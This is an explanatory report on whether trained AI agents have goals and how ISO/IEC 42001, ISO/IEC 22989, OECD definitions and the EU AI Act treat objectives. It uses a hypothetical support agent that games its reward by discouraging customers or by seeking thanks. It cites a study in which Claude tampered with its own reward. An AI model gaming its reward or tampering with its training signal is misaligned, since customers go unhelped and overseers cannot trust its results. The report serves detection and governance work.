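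All of these agents were small networks that learned only from the game. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about customers and broken appliances before it handles its first ticket, which might make the intended goal easier to learn or might supply many more unintended goals. The game experiments show that the failure happens under controlled conditions, but they don't give a rate that the retailer could apply to its own agent.

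### Whether a trained model has goals at all

So far, "goal" has been shorthand for what an agent's behaviour tends to bring about. Researchers disagree about how much more it can mean.

AI researcher Alex Turner argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that people misread it as something an agent wants. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognize rubbish and carry it to the bin, but doesn't automatically make the robot seek button presses. Turner compared this with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about other things.

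The essay defines a "reward optimizer" strictly, as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Under that definition, policy B isn't necessarily a reward optimizer. It discourages customers because doing so earned reward in training, and it might continue if the retailer turned off the reward. A reward optimizer would change the ticket records at least as readily if it had access to them.

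Turner limited his argument to the policy gradient methods described above. He accepted that some algorithms do converge on a policy that maximizes reward, under conditions that he thinks real agents can't meet, such as trying every possible action. Others think these exceptions matter more than he allows. The writer Gwern, for example, holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to the question thread *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Part of the dispute is resolved by specifying whether "target" means what the training algorithm selects for or what the resulting policy pursues. The algorithm selects for reward by design, but that doesn't settle what the policy will pursue.

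In a later post, Turner argued that the spread of reward hacking in language models does not refute his essay, which was about pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He said nearly all of this reward hacking is specification gaming, in which the model finds an unintended way to produce an output that scores well. He cited *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

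The distinction seems right, and it clears up much confusion. The Anthropic result is weaker support, because tampering is only one way of pursuing reward. TurnTrout says that nobody knows how to test reliably for the others, since different motives can produce the same behaviour. Even when a model's reasoning mentions wanting a high reward, "reward" might just be shorthand for doing well. He has also dropped one of his original arguments, that a system can't learn to seek reward before it has the concept. Language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

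An alternative is to define goals by behaviour alone. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the "intended objective", which is the reward used in training, from the "behavioral objective", which is the reward the agent appears to be optimizing. To decide whether an agent has a behavioral objective, they compare two explanations for its path: that it is pursuing a goal, or that it is following a fixed rule. In a small grid maze, they put the probability of being goal-directed at 0.9999 for an agent that walked confidently to the wrong square and 0.07 for one that got stuck and moved at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments because it requires a list of possible goals and a judgement of how likely each one is.

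Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses its abilities to reach a goal that someone has given it. Their measure is:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it could first take as many rough measurements of the blocks as it liked. If towers built from random pairs averaged 15 cm, and the model's measuring skill in a separate test implied that it could average 17 cm, then an actual average of 16 cm would give it a goal-directedness of 0.5, because it achieved half of the possible gain over random choice.

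The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements than they could have, and encouraging prompts helped only a little. Newer models may well do better. The measure requires a known goal, so it could show that the support agent was not fully using its abilities, but not that it was pursuing thanks.

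Looking inside a model might help identify the goal it has learned. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with openly available parameters, navigate a grid to a goal square. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map.

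In the behavioural tests, when the grid contained a key but no door for it to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. This could reflect a second goal, a habit left over from reading about games, or distraction, and the counts alone don't show which. Arghal and colleagues conclude that researchers need to examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour, but they also say that no established method can reliably attribute goals to such systems. They used their own probes to look for a goal location that they had set themselves and so already knew.

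Some failures may involve no goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give a model the same task many times and split its errors into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the support agent answers the same ticket ten times and solves the problem six times. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.6. The squared bias is then (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Together they equal the error rate of 0.40. Variance makes up 60% of the error, and this share is what the paper calls "error-incoherence". An agent that failed all ten times would have an error-incoherence of 0.

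On tests that included science questions and programming tasks, models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but often less coherent on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They argue that this makes research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

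Separating inconsistent errors from consistent ones helps the retailer, because an agent that leaves different customers with a cold house each time needs a different repair from one that always fails the same way. But consistent errors don't prove that an agent has a goal. An agent that always quotes last year's returns policy has a large bias and may simply have out-of-date information.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these measures can be objective. Their example is a mouse in a maze. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so on some definitions a mouse that wanders at random is pursuing cheese perfectly. Even when there is cheese, the mouse's path can't show whether its goal is that piece, any piece, or just an end to its hunger. Probes have the same problem,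 because someone has to decide which examples of goals to train them on. On this view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen model fits the system.

The objection is a good one against anyone who claims to have found a system's one true goal. The support agent's behaviour might fit "obtain thanks", "obtain thanks quickly" and "end the conversation politely" equally well, and there may be no fact that settles which is right. The retailer doesn't need to choose between them, because an agent with any of these goals would avoid telling a customer to send the thermostat back, while an agent with the goal "solve the problem" would not. The retailer can check for that avoidance on a hundred tickets.

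## What official definitions say about a system's own objectives

Researchers may disagree about whether a trained model has goals, but standards committees and lawmakers still have to define AI. Their definitions refer to objectives or goals, and usually connect these with a system rather than an organization. ISO/IEC 42001 takes one such definition, that of "AI system", from a separate vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), whose terms it adopts in clause 3.

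### "AI system", "AI agent" and "autonomy"

The vocabulary comes from Subcommittee 42, which also wrote ISO/IEC 42001. These entries are the most relevant to what a system pursues:

- An AI system (3.1.4) is an engineered system that produces outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, "for a given set of human-defined objectives".
- An AI agent (3.1.1) is an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and "takes actions to achieve its goals".
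- Autonomy (3.1.5) is a system's ability to change its goal, or the domain in which people meant it to work, without outside intervention, control or oversight.

Clause 3.1 defines 35 terms related to AI but not "objective" or "goal", so readers have to work out from context what these words mean.

The retailer's support agent is an AI system under these definitions because it produces replies for objectives that people at the retailer defined. It is also an AI agent because it reads customers' messages and acts on them. But the entry for "AI agent" doesn't specify who sets "its goals". A heating thermostat also senses its environment and acts to reach a goal, the temperature its owner selected. So an agent's goals could be only the ones that somebody gave it, or they could include a learned goal that nobody chose.

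The entry doesn't imply that agents want things. In the introduction, ISO/IEC explain that they don't intend words such as "knowledge", "learning" and "decisions" to anthropomorphize AI systems. "Goal" isn't among their examples, but the list is open-ended, so the same caution presumably applies.

An agent could pursue the wrong goal for years without meeting the definition of autonomy, which mentions a system changing its goal. The agent that learned to seek thanks never changed its goal. It acquired the goal in training, while the engineers were in control, and kept it when the retailer started selling smart thermostats and customers' problems changed. If staff can still override the agent or switch it off, it is "heteronomous" (3.1.16), meaning that it operates under the constraint of outside intervention, control or oversight.

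An agent that rewrote its own instructions from "solve the problem" to "obtain thanks" without oversight would come much closer to meeting the definition of "autonomous". The vocabulary's term for a system that works unattended is "automated" (3.1.7), though people often call any such system "autonomous".

The note to entry 3.2.7, on "ground truth", comes closer to the problem of a wrong training objective. The entry defines the term as the value of the target variable for a labelled item, but according to the note, this label doesn't always match the real world. In the retailer's model for recognizing unsolved problems, a ticket labelled "solved" might belong to a customer who gave up. Training would then reduce the loss by making the model repeat the mistake. The note covers only labels, but a reward for closed tickets may have the same problem, because a closed ticket doesn't always mean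 that the customer's problem was solved.

### Two kinds of objective in one standard

ISO/IEC 42001 adopts this vocabulary, which gives it a second use of "objective" alongside its own definition in clause 3.6, whose notes treat AI objectives as the organization's. To test whether the two uses conflict, we can put the wording of clause 3.6 into the definition of an AI system. The definition then describes a system that produces outputs for a given set of human-defined "results to be achieved". This still makes sense, because people at the retailer defined the result of solving at least 85% of problems by 30 June.

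"Human-defined objectives" could mean the results that people want from a system, in which case there is hardly any conflict. The phrase could also mean the loss or reward that engineers write for training. The definition doesn't distinguish between the two, even though they can differ. For example, a reward for closed tickets can favour an agent that solves fewer problems.

The entry for "AI agent" is harder to reconcile with clause 3.6, because "its goals" refers to the agent's goals, and Note 3 to clause 3.6 allows "goal" as another word for an objective. A reader could therefore conclude that an AI agent has its own objectives under ISO/IEC 42001, although under Note 4 the organization sets the AI objectives. The drafters probably didn't intend this reading, since they took Note 3 from the shared template.

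The committee did notice a similar problem with "planning", which in AI means computation that puts together a series of actions to reach a specified goal. In a note to entry 3.1.26, the committee warns that in AI management standards, planning can also be a human activity. ISO/IEC published this note in July 2022, 17 months before ISO/IEC 42001, so the committee was already considering how the vocabulary would work in a management standard. Clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 is titled "AI objectives and planning to achieve them", but the vocabulary has no similar warning about "objectives".

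### Whether "human-defined" excludes learned goals

The committee can't have meant "human-defined objectives" to cover everything an AI system pursues. Nobody at the retailer defined "obtain thanks" as an objective, so on that reading an agent with this goal wouldn't fully fit the definition of an AI system. A standard for managing AI systems would then be hard to apply to the agents that most needed managing.

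The phrase makes more sense as a description of what people built the system to do. The retailer built its agent to solve customers' problems, and that remains true whatever the agent learned. On this reading, the definition neither rules out learned goals nor covers them.

A supplier can't use the definition as evidence that its agent pursues only objectives that people chose, because every AI system meets the definition, including those that have gone wrong. An auditor also can't cite it as a reason to demand a search for learned goals. That reason would have to come from the standard's requirements and controls.

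### The OECD's explicit and implicit objectives

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, used to define an AI system with the same phrase that the ISO/IEC vocabulary still uses. The OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI referred to "a given set of human-defined objectives". The vocabulary also has an annex that compares its account of an AI system's life cycle with the OECD's, so the committee probably borrowed the phrase from the OECD.

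The OECD (2024) published a memorandum to explain a revised definition that its member countries had approved in November 2023. The countries removed "human-defined" and inserted "explicit or implicit", so that an AI system now works out how to generate outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". The article OECD's *What is AI?* restates much of the memorandum, though its authors add that their opinions aren't necessarily the organization's official views. It lists four kinds of objective, which can overlap:

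- **Explicit and human-defined.** The developer encodes the objective directly, for example as an objective function. The article puts reinforcement-learning systems here, so this is the place for the support agent's reward.
- **Implicit in rules and policies.** A driving system might contain a rule to stop at red lights, but not the aim of avoiding accidents. Similarly, the retailer's agent might have a rule to pass refund disputes to a person, without any record in the software that the purpose is to treat customers fairly.
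- **Implicit in training data.** A system learns to emulate its data, as a language model does with human writing. If the retailer trained an agent to imitate employees who earned a bonus for short calls, it might learn to hurry customers.
- **Not fully known in advance.** Some systems learn what people want by interacting with them, like a recommender system that uses feedback to build up a picture of each user's preferences.

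The article acknowledges that engineers may not know which objectives are implicit in the data. This is an important change from "human-defined" because a system can then have an objective that none of its developers could name.

The goal "obtain thanks" is harder to classify. The agent learned it under the corrected reward, so the explicit objective was good. The unwanted goal came from a pattern in the training tickets.

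The third kind, objectives implicit in training data, therefore seems the closest, but it doesn't fit exactly. The OECD article describes it as a case where nobody programmed the ultimate objective and the system learned by emulation, whereas the retailer's engineers did program an objective and the agent learned from rewards. Since the kinds can overlap, the reward could go under "explicit" and the goal under "implicit in training data". But the list doesn't indicate that an implicit objective might conflict with the explicit one, or that an agent might pursue the implicit objective to the detriment of the explicit one.

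The article also maintains that the setting of an AI system's objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who began the development, even if the objectives are implicit. This supports reading "human-defined" as a statement about origins. In the retailer's case, people chose the training tickets and the reward, and decided when to stop training. The goal resulted from these decisions, but nobody decided that the agent should seek thanks. Tracing a goal to people helps decide who should fix it, but it doesn't show that anyone defined it or knew about it.

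Some AI systems can also develop "implicit sub-objectives" or set objectives for other systems, according to the OECD article. Suppose the support agent asks a second agent to find the fastest way to get a thermostat's display working. The second agent's objective comes directly from a machine and only indirectly from a human. If the support agent is seeking thanks, its request may result in a working display but leave the heating off.

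"Sub-objective" suggests a smaller goal that serves a larger one, but some learned goals serve the larger one only at first. For example, the key-collecting agent that Langosco and colleagues trained kept collecting more keys than it needed to open chests.

The OECD article is more helpful on systems that continue to learn after deployment. Later learning can invalidate the assurances developers gave at deployment. They would need assurances about every future version, which is considerably harder than testing a system that stays the same. The article suggests making automated tests part of the adaptation process. If the retailer's agent retrained itself every week, the retailer would need to repeat its check on a hundred tickets with unwelcome answers just as often.

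### Objectives and intended purpose in the EU AI Act

Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act also refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", in wording very close to the OECD's. The Act's definition has legal force because it determines which software the Act can regulate. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, dated 29 July 2025, divide the definition into seven elements, the fourth of which is "AI system objectives". The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

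In its guidelines, the European Commission defines explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes directly into the system. Its examples are optimizing a cost function or a cumulative reward, so the term means almost the same thing as "training objective" in machine learning.

Implicit objectives are goals that nobody has stated but that people may deduce from a system's behaviour or its underlying assumptions. They can arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. Of these official texts, the Commission's comes closest to describing a learned goal. "Obtain thanks" fits it well, because the retailer could infer that goal from how the agent avoids unwelcome answers, and the goal arose from a pattern in the training tickets. It fits better here than in the OECD's list because the Commission doesn't require the system to have copied its data.

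However, deducing a goal from behaviour is harder than the guidelines suggest. As Rajcic and Søgaard argue, the same behaviour can fit several goals, and nothing in the guidelines helps people choose between them.

The European Commission's guidelines also allow for an objective that exists only during development, because an element of the definition may be present in only one of two phases, building or use. The support agent's reward formula is in the training code, and its absence from the finished model wouldn't exclude the agent from the definition.

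Recital 12 of the Act, an explanatory passage in its preamble, adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. The guidelines call objectives "internal to the system" and the intended purpose "externally oriented". Their example is a company's virtual assistant. Its objectives might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks.

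Whether the assistant achieves its purpose depends on the system's objectives, how the assistant fits into the department's work, the data it uses and the instructions that come with it. The retailer's assistant could be very good at finding the right answer in the returns policy and still fail in its intended purpose because somebody gave it last year's policy.

But the Commission's own example shows that the line between internal objectives and external purpose is unclear. "Answer questions accurately and with few failures" sounds like something a manager would ask for. It is not a cost function, and nobody had to deduce it from the assistant's behaviour. If the company added a percentage and a date, it could adopt this under clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the organization's AI objectives.

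The "internal" objectives in the guidelines therefore include a formula from training, a tendency people infer from behaviour, and a level of performance people want. In an ideal system, the three would coincide. In the support agent, they are a reward for confirmed solutions, a habit of seeking thanks, and the 85% target. If a shop asked a supplier for the system's objectives, the supplier could give any of the three and cite the guidelines in support.

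This ambiguity may not matter much in law, because having an objective has little effect on whether software counts as an AI system. The European Commission excludes simple tools, such as one that predicts how long a support request will take by averaging past requests, because a basic statistical rule can achieve their performance. Yet even that tool has an objective in the mathematical sense, since the average is the single prediction that minimizes squared loss on the past requests. If three requests took 2, 4 and 9 hours, the average is 5, and its squared errors add up to 9 + 1 + 16 = 26. Predicting 4 hours instead gives 4 + 0 + 25 = 29.

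Even when software meets the definition, the definition does not require anyone to find out what the software's objectives are. According to the European Commission, the Act imposes no regulatory requirements on the vast majority of AI systems. The Act regulates general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter, which has its own code of practice and is not covered by the guidelines.

The Commission compared its interpretation of "inference" with the ISO/IEC vocabulary's definition and concluded that it doesn't contradict that definition. It made no such comparison for objectives, which the vocabulary describes as "human-defined" and the Act as "explicit or implicit".

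The two texts also differ on autonomy. Under recital 12 of the Act, a system needs only some independence from human involvement to count as autonomous, so the support agent is autonomous to a degree. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the agent is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or domain of use without oversight. A supplier could therefore correctly describe the same agent as autonomous in one document and not autonomous in another.

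### The support agent under each definition

The table below applies the definitions to the agent that the retailer trained with the corrected reward and that learned to seek thanks.

| Definition | Objective or goal that it covers | Whether "obtain thanks" fits |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 3.6 | The retailer's target of solving 85% of problems | No, unless people at the retailer adopt it |
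| ISO/IEC 22989, "AI system" | The target or the reward, since people defined both | No |
| ISO/IEC 22989, "AI agent" | The agent's goals, with no mention of who set them | Yes, if these include learned goals |
| OECD | The reward, and objectives implicit in rules or data | Probably, as implicit in training data |
| AI Act, as the European Commission reads it | The reward, and goals that people can deduce from behaviour | Yes, as an implicit objective |

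A retailer in the EU might need to use both ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. Its "AI objective" under the standard would be the 85% target, while "the objectives of the AI system" under the Act could include the reward and the pursuit of thanks. An employee who copied the entry from one document into the other would leave out the learned goal, even though the Commission's guidelines allow for it. The retailer could prevent this by recording the target, the reward and any goals inferred from tests under separate headings.

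### Whether the ISO/IEC definitions are changing

Nothing in the current amendments to the ISO/IEC vocabulary suggests that it will follow the OECD and drop "human-defined". ISO/IEC (2025) put a draft first amendment to a vote from 25 August to 17 November 2025. The draft covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce new content such as text or images. It adds terms such as "foundation model", "large language model" and "prompt", but leaves the definitions of "AI system", "AI agent" and "autonomy" unchanged.

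The new entry for "prompt" is relevant to a retailer that buys a general-purpose model instead of training one. It defines a prompt as input that gives a generative AI system overarching instructions. An instruction such as "Keep tickets closed for seven days" would give the system a human-defined objective without changing the reward or loss used to train the model.

ISO/IEC had not published the European version of the amendment by April 2026, and the listing gave a publication date of 17 March 2027. The 2022 definitions therefore appear to remain in force as of October 2026. They also apply in Europe, because CEN and CENELEC adopted the ISO/IEC vocabulary unchanged in June 2023.

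ISO/IEC began work on a second amendment in October 2025 but haven't announced its subject, so it could conceivably deal with objectives. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the working group on foundational standards intends to monitor terminology and assess whether to revise its existing standards over the next 36 months.

ISO/IEC 23053, a companion standard on systems that use machine learning, is also changing. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025), a draft amendment that the British standards body BSI released for comment in August 2025, covers generative AI. Work on another amendment, ISO's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML) — Amendment 2*, started that October. A committee could use ISO/IEC 23053 to separate training objectives from organizational ones, since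 the vocabulary already refers readers to that standard for details of some training methods.

The draft amendment to the vocabulary includes a passage on AI alignment, which it describes as the effort to ensure that an AI system's use and outcomes match people's values and expectations, as well as "human-centric objectives". This description is much closer to what AI researchers mean by "alignment" than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. But the passage would go in clause 5.18, on societal impact, rather than among the definitions in clause 3. ISO/IEC 42001 adopts the vocabulary's terms and definitions, so it's unclear whether the standard would adopt this passage too.

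The passage concerns use and outcomes, not what a system has learned to pursue, so it is broad enough to cover both a bad reward and a learned goal that departs from a good reward. Either can leave customers with unsolved problems. But the passage gives no reason to look for an unwanted goal before outcomes get worse. The agent that sought thanks solved nearly all of its customers' problems in training, so outcomes alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong until the retailer began selling thermostats.

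## Where the controls could catch a wrong training objective or learned goal

None of the definitions requires anyone to look for an unwanted goal, so any reason ISO/IEC 42001 gives the retailer to look must be in the controls. Most of the relevant controls are in A.6, which covers the life cycle of an AI system (ISO/IEC, 2023). Suppose the retailer includes all of these controls in its statement of applicability, follows the guidance in Annex B conscientiously, and applies the controls to two versions of its support agent. The discouraging agent was rewarded for closed tickets and learned to talk customers out of reopening them, while the thanks-seeking agent was rewarded for confirmed solutions and learned to obtain thanks.

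People write down a training objective, so a reviewer can read it and object before training begins. A learned goal forms during training, and people have to infer it from the agent's behaviour or internal activity. A control that requires only a document could therefore expose the discouraging agent's reward, but someone has to observe the thanks-seeking agent's behaviour or study its internals to discover its goal.

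### Objectives and requirements

Under control A.6.1.2, the retailer documents objectives for responsible development and builds measures for achieving them into the development process. B.6.1.2 gives fairness as an example, but the retailer might choose candour, meaning the agent tells customers the truth about whether it can fix their problem. In training, the measure could be a penalty each time the agent gives up on a ticket that an employee then solves.

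This penalty could have prevented the discouraging agent. On hard tickets, half of which were repairable, discouragement earned 0.75 on average and attempting a repair earned 0.50. With a penalty p for giving up on a repairable ticket, discouragement would earn 0.75 − 0.5p on average, so attempting a repair would earn more if p were above 0.5.

But B.6.1.2 leaves the choice of objective to the retailer. The retailer already has an AI objective that measures solved problems by closed tickets, so its engineers could follow the guidance by rewarding closed tickets in training, and they would produce the discouraging agent. The guidance would probably not catch the thanks-seeking agent either way, since that agent's reward already matched what the retailer wanted.

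Control A.6.2.2 covers requirements for new systems and for material enhancements to existing ones. According to B.6.2.2, the organization should document "the rationale for developing an AI system and its goals". There are several ways to read "its goals":

- the business results that the retailer expects from the project, such as cheaper support
- what the retailer wants the agent to do, which is to solve customers' problems
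- the reward that the engineers will use in training
- whatever the agent ends up pursuing.

The surrounding text favours the first two readings. It lists two factors to consider: why the organization is developing the system, such as a business case or a government policy, and how the model can be trained. The second factor could include the reward, but the text doesn't mention it. The learned goal is the least plausible reading because the retailer writes this document before there is an agent to observe. The retailer should revisit the requirements if the agent can't operate as intended or if new information arises, so it could add a learned goal once it has found one.

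Grammatically, the text could also mean that the retailer gives a rationale for the goals themselves. That would be useful, because someone would have to explain why closed tickets are a good proxy for solved problems.

On the most likely reading, the retailer would write "solve customers' problems" for both agents. That is a good goal, and someone reading it would not see either failure. The retailer also wouldn't write a new document when it started selling thermostats, because that changes what it sells but not the agent.

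### Design documents

Control A.6.2.3 requires documentation of the agent's design and development, based on the retailer's objectives and requirements. The design choices in B.6.2.3 include the machine-learning approach, the learning algorithm, the type of model, how the developers intend to train it, and how people can interact with it. The list doesn't mention a loss or a reward.

B.4.4, on tooling, adds "optimization methods". The retailer could describe its method in full, down to the step size, without recording what the method optimizes. The same method with the same settings could train one agent to keep tickets closed and another to get problems solved.

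A careful engineer would describe the reward under the heading on how the developers intend to train the model. But someone could write only "policy gradient training on last year's tickets" under that heading, and a reviewer checking the list would find nothing missing, even though the reward was left out.

If the engineer does include the reward, the entry might read, "1 if the ticket stays closed for seven days, otherwise 0. Stands for: problem solved." A support supervisor with no knowledge of machine learning could ask whether tickets also stay closed when customers give up. This is probably the cheapest point to catch a bad reward, because the retailer hasn't yet paid for any training. The supervisor would not object to the thanks-seeking agent's entry, "1 if the customer confirms by phone that the problem is gone".

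The guidance on data helps a little more with the thanks-seeking agent. B.4.3 recommends recording when the organization last updated its data, and B.7.2 suggests considering how well the training data represent the conditions of use. Once the retailer starts selling thermostats, either step could help it notice that none of the training tickets are about them.

Before then, the comparison in B.7.2 would wrongly reassure the engineers. The training tickets closely represent the retailer's ordinary work, in which a grateful customer nearly always has a solved problem. To separate gratitude from solutions, the engineers would need an unrepresentative set of tickets, with far more unwelcome answers than customers usually get.

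### Why both agents can pass their tests

Control A.6.2.4 requires the retailer to define verification and validation measures and criteria for using them. Verification usually means checking a system against its specification, and validation means checking that it serves its intended use. B.6.2.4 lets the organization choose the criteria, which can include acceptable error rates and a minimum level of performance.

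Suppose the retailer tests the discouraging agent on 1,000 new tickets and requires at least 85% of them to stay closed for seven days. About 90% do, so the agent passes. The honest agent from the earlier comparison, which solved 80% of problems and discouraged nobody, would fail.

Testing on more tickets wouldn't help, because the test estimates the same expected reward that training raised, only on different tickets. With 10,000 tickets, the retailer would estimate the wrong quantity more precisely and be more confident in releasing the wrong agent.

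For the thanks-seeking agent, suppose the retailer uses a better criterion, that at least 85% of customers confirm a solution by phone. Let q be the share of test tickets on which the customer thanks the agent although the problem remains. An agent that obtains thanks on every ticket then scores:

share of problems solved = 1 − q

The agent fails the test only if q is above 0.15. In tickets like those used in training, q is 0.02, so the agent scores 98%. A test set of 200 such tickets would contain about four in which thanks and solutions don't coincide, and an engineer who looked at those four would probably attribute the failures to ordinary error. On thermostat tickets, q is 0.35 and the agent scores 65%, but the test set includes no thermostat tickets.

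B.6.2.4 suggests considering how well test data represent the intended domain of use. Representative data are useful for estimating how often an agent will fail next month if nothing changes, but they are poor for working out what the agent is pursuing, because they keep q at 2%.

ISO/IEC give more useful guidance in B.6.2.6, where they note that performance assessment can require the "controlled introduction of erroneous or spurious data". The drafters probably had faulty inputs in mind, but the retailer could cite this passage to justify a test with simulated customers who say thank you while their heating is still off. An agent whose learned goal was only to be thanked would tend to close the ticket, while one whose goal was to solve the problem would ask another question.

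### Monitoring and "design goals"

Control A.6.2.6 requires the retailer to define what it needs for the agent's ongoing operation, including performance monitoring. B.6.2.6 includes "success rates in resolving problems" among its suggested criteria, which is almost exactly what the retailer should be measuring.

B.6.2.6 also recommends identifying all the relevant metrics for each criterion, including "interdependences between metrics", and considering how non-AI processes perform. This advice could expose the discouraging agent. Suppose customers returned 5 products for every 100 closed tickets when the retailer used a call centre, and return 12 now that it uses the agent. If more tickets are also staying closed, customers may be giving up on repairs. The retailer would have to think of looking at returns, but the guidance gives it a reason to compare the two figures.

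B.6.2.6 uses "design goals" twice, both times about making sure that a system "continues to meet" them. One passage concerns systems that keep learning in service, and the other concerns systems whose performance changes because the data change. "Design goals" most naturally means the goals the designers chose, so the phrase probably refers to the same idea as "its goals" in B.6.2.2.

The word "continues" implies that the system initially met its design goals, but the discouraging agent never did. If the retailer counted closed tickets at release and still counts them, the figure stays near 90% and nothing seems to have changed.

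Monitoring is more likely to catch the thanks-seeking agent, because its results do change. If the retailer is still phoning customers, it will hear from people whose heating doesn't work. Even the old count of closed tickets might fall, since those customers have a strong reason to reopen their tickets.

But an overall figure can hide much of this. If thermostats make up 5% of tickets, the share of problems solved is:

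0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.65 ≈ 0.96

A fall from 98% to 96% is easy to ignore. A breakdown by product would show 65% for thermostats, and someone would probably investigate.

The investigation might still stop too early. For systems that don't learn in service, B.6.2.6 says that a change in performance is usually due to "concept or data drift", meaning that the incoming data, or the right responses to them, have changed since training. It also says that monitoring can identify a need to retrain. Retraining on thermostat tickets could well fix the agent, because seeking thanks would earn only 0.65 on them. Retraining on the full mix of tickets would correct it less strongly, since seeking thanks would still earn about 0.96. In either case, an engineer who writes "data drift" in the report doesn't have to ask what the agent was pursuing, and the problem could come back with the next new product.

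### Logs and human reviewers

Control A.6.2.8 lets the retailer decide when to keep event logs, as long as it keeps them while the agent is in use. The retailer doesn't have to log training, so it might have no record of the rewards the agent earned as it learned to discourage customers.

The log contents suggested in B.6.2.8 include the time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside its intended range of operation. An automatic filter for unusual outputs would probably miss both agents, whose messages are polite and on topic. If the logs include the conversations, they could still contain the evidence. An employee could search for every conversation in which the agent told a customer that nothing more could be done, but someone would have to suspect a problem first.

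B.9.3 suggests having human reviewers who check a system's outputs and have the authority to override its decisions. Even careful reading of the conversations may not be enough to catch a wrong objective or goal, because a reviewer will see the discouraging agent give a plausible explanation of why a kettle is beyond repair, and will see a happy customer in the thanks-seeking agent's conversations.

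Reviewers can judge an agent better with information that didn't come from it. The retailer could give a technician 50 hard tickets that the agent had declared hopeless. If repairs work on half of all hard tickets, the technician would solve about 25, which would be strong evidence that the agent had declared fixable problems hopeless. For the thanks-seeking agent, the reviewer could phone grateful customers the next morning to ask whether the house is warm.

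Four other controls could bring in evidence from outside the engineering team:

| Control | What the retailer might produce | Discouraging agent | Thanks-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.3.3, reporting of concerns | A confidential way for staff to raise problems | Could show if shop staff meet customers who gave up | Could show once shop staff hear about cold houses |
| A.6.2.5, deployment | A release checklist that includes user testing | Could show if testers report back on whether their problems were solved | Unlikely to show unless testers bring unfamiliar products |
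| A.8.3, external reporting | A form on which customers can report harm | Might not show, as people who have given up may not fill in a form | Likely to show after thermostat sales begin |
| A.9.4, intended use | A check that tickets match the agent's documentation | Wouldn't show | Thermostats would show as a new kind of ticket, but the learned goal wouldn't |

### When the retailer buys the agent

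A retailer that buys a finished agent can't review the reward unless the supplier discloses it. B.10.3 recommends making sure that the supplier delivers "appropriate and adequate documentation" and refers to the lists in B.6.2.7 and B.8.2. Those lists include the intended purpose, design choices, assumptions about data, and verification and validation records. They don't include the reward, so a supplier could send every listed item without disclosing the reward.

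The buyer can still study the agent's behaviour as the builder could, by phoning customers, having a technician rework hopeless tickets and trying out unwelcome answers. So a learned goal is not necessarily harder for a buyer to detect than for a builder that relies on behavioural tests, although a builder can also examine the model's internals.

Under B.10.4, a supplier whose system is valid for a certain domain of use should tell its customers the limits of that domain. This could help with thermostats, because if the supplier's documents cover only kettles, toasters and vacuum cleaners, the retailer has a reason to test the agent before letting it answer questions about heating.

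Under B.10.3, a retailer that finds a problem should require the supplier to correct it. This is easier if the contract already obliges the supplier to disclose what it rewarded in training, share its test results and give notice before retraining. A small shop may not be able to get these terms from a large supplier. Under B.10.3, it should also consider the risk each supplier poses when deciding whom to buy from and how much to monitor them, so it could choose another supplier or check the agent more often.

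### The argument that the standard is open enough

The drafters have a reasonable defense for not mentioning reward in the standard. The lists in B.6.2.3 and B.4.4 are explicitly "not limited to" the items they name. A note to clause 6.1.3 describes the controls in Annex A as "not exhaustive", and clause 6.1.3 d) requires an organization to identify any further controls it needs. ISO/IEC's rules also exclude product test methods from management-system standards, so technical detail has to go elsewhere.

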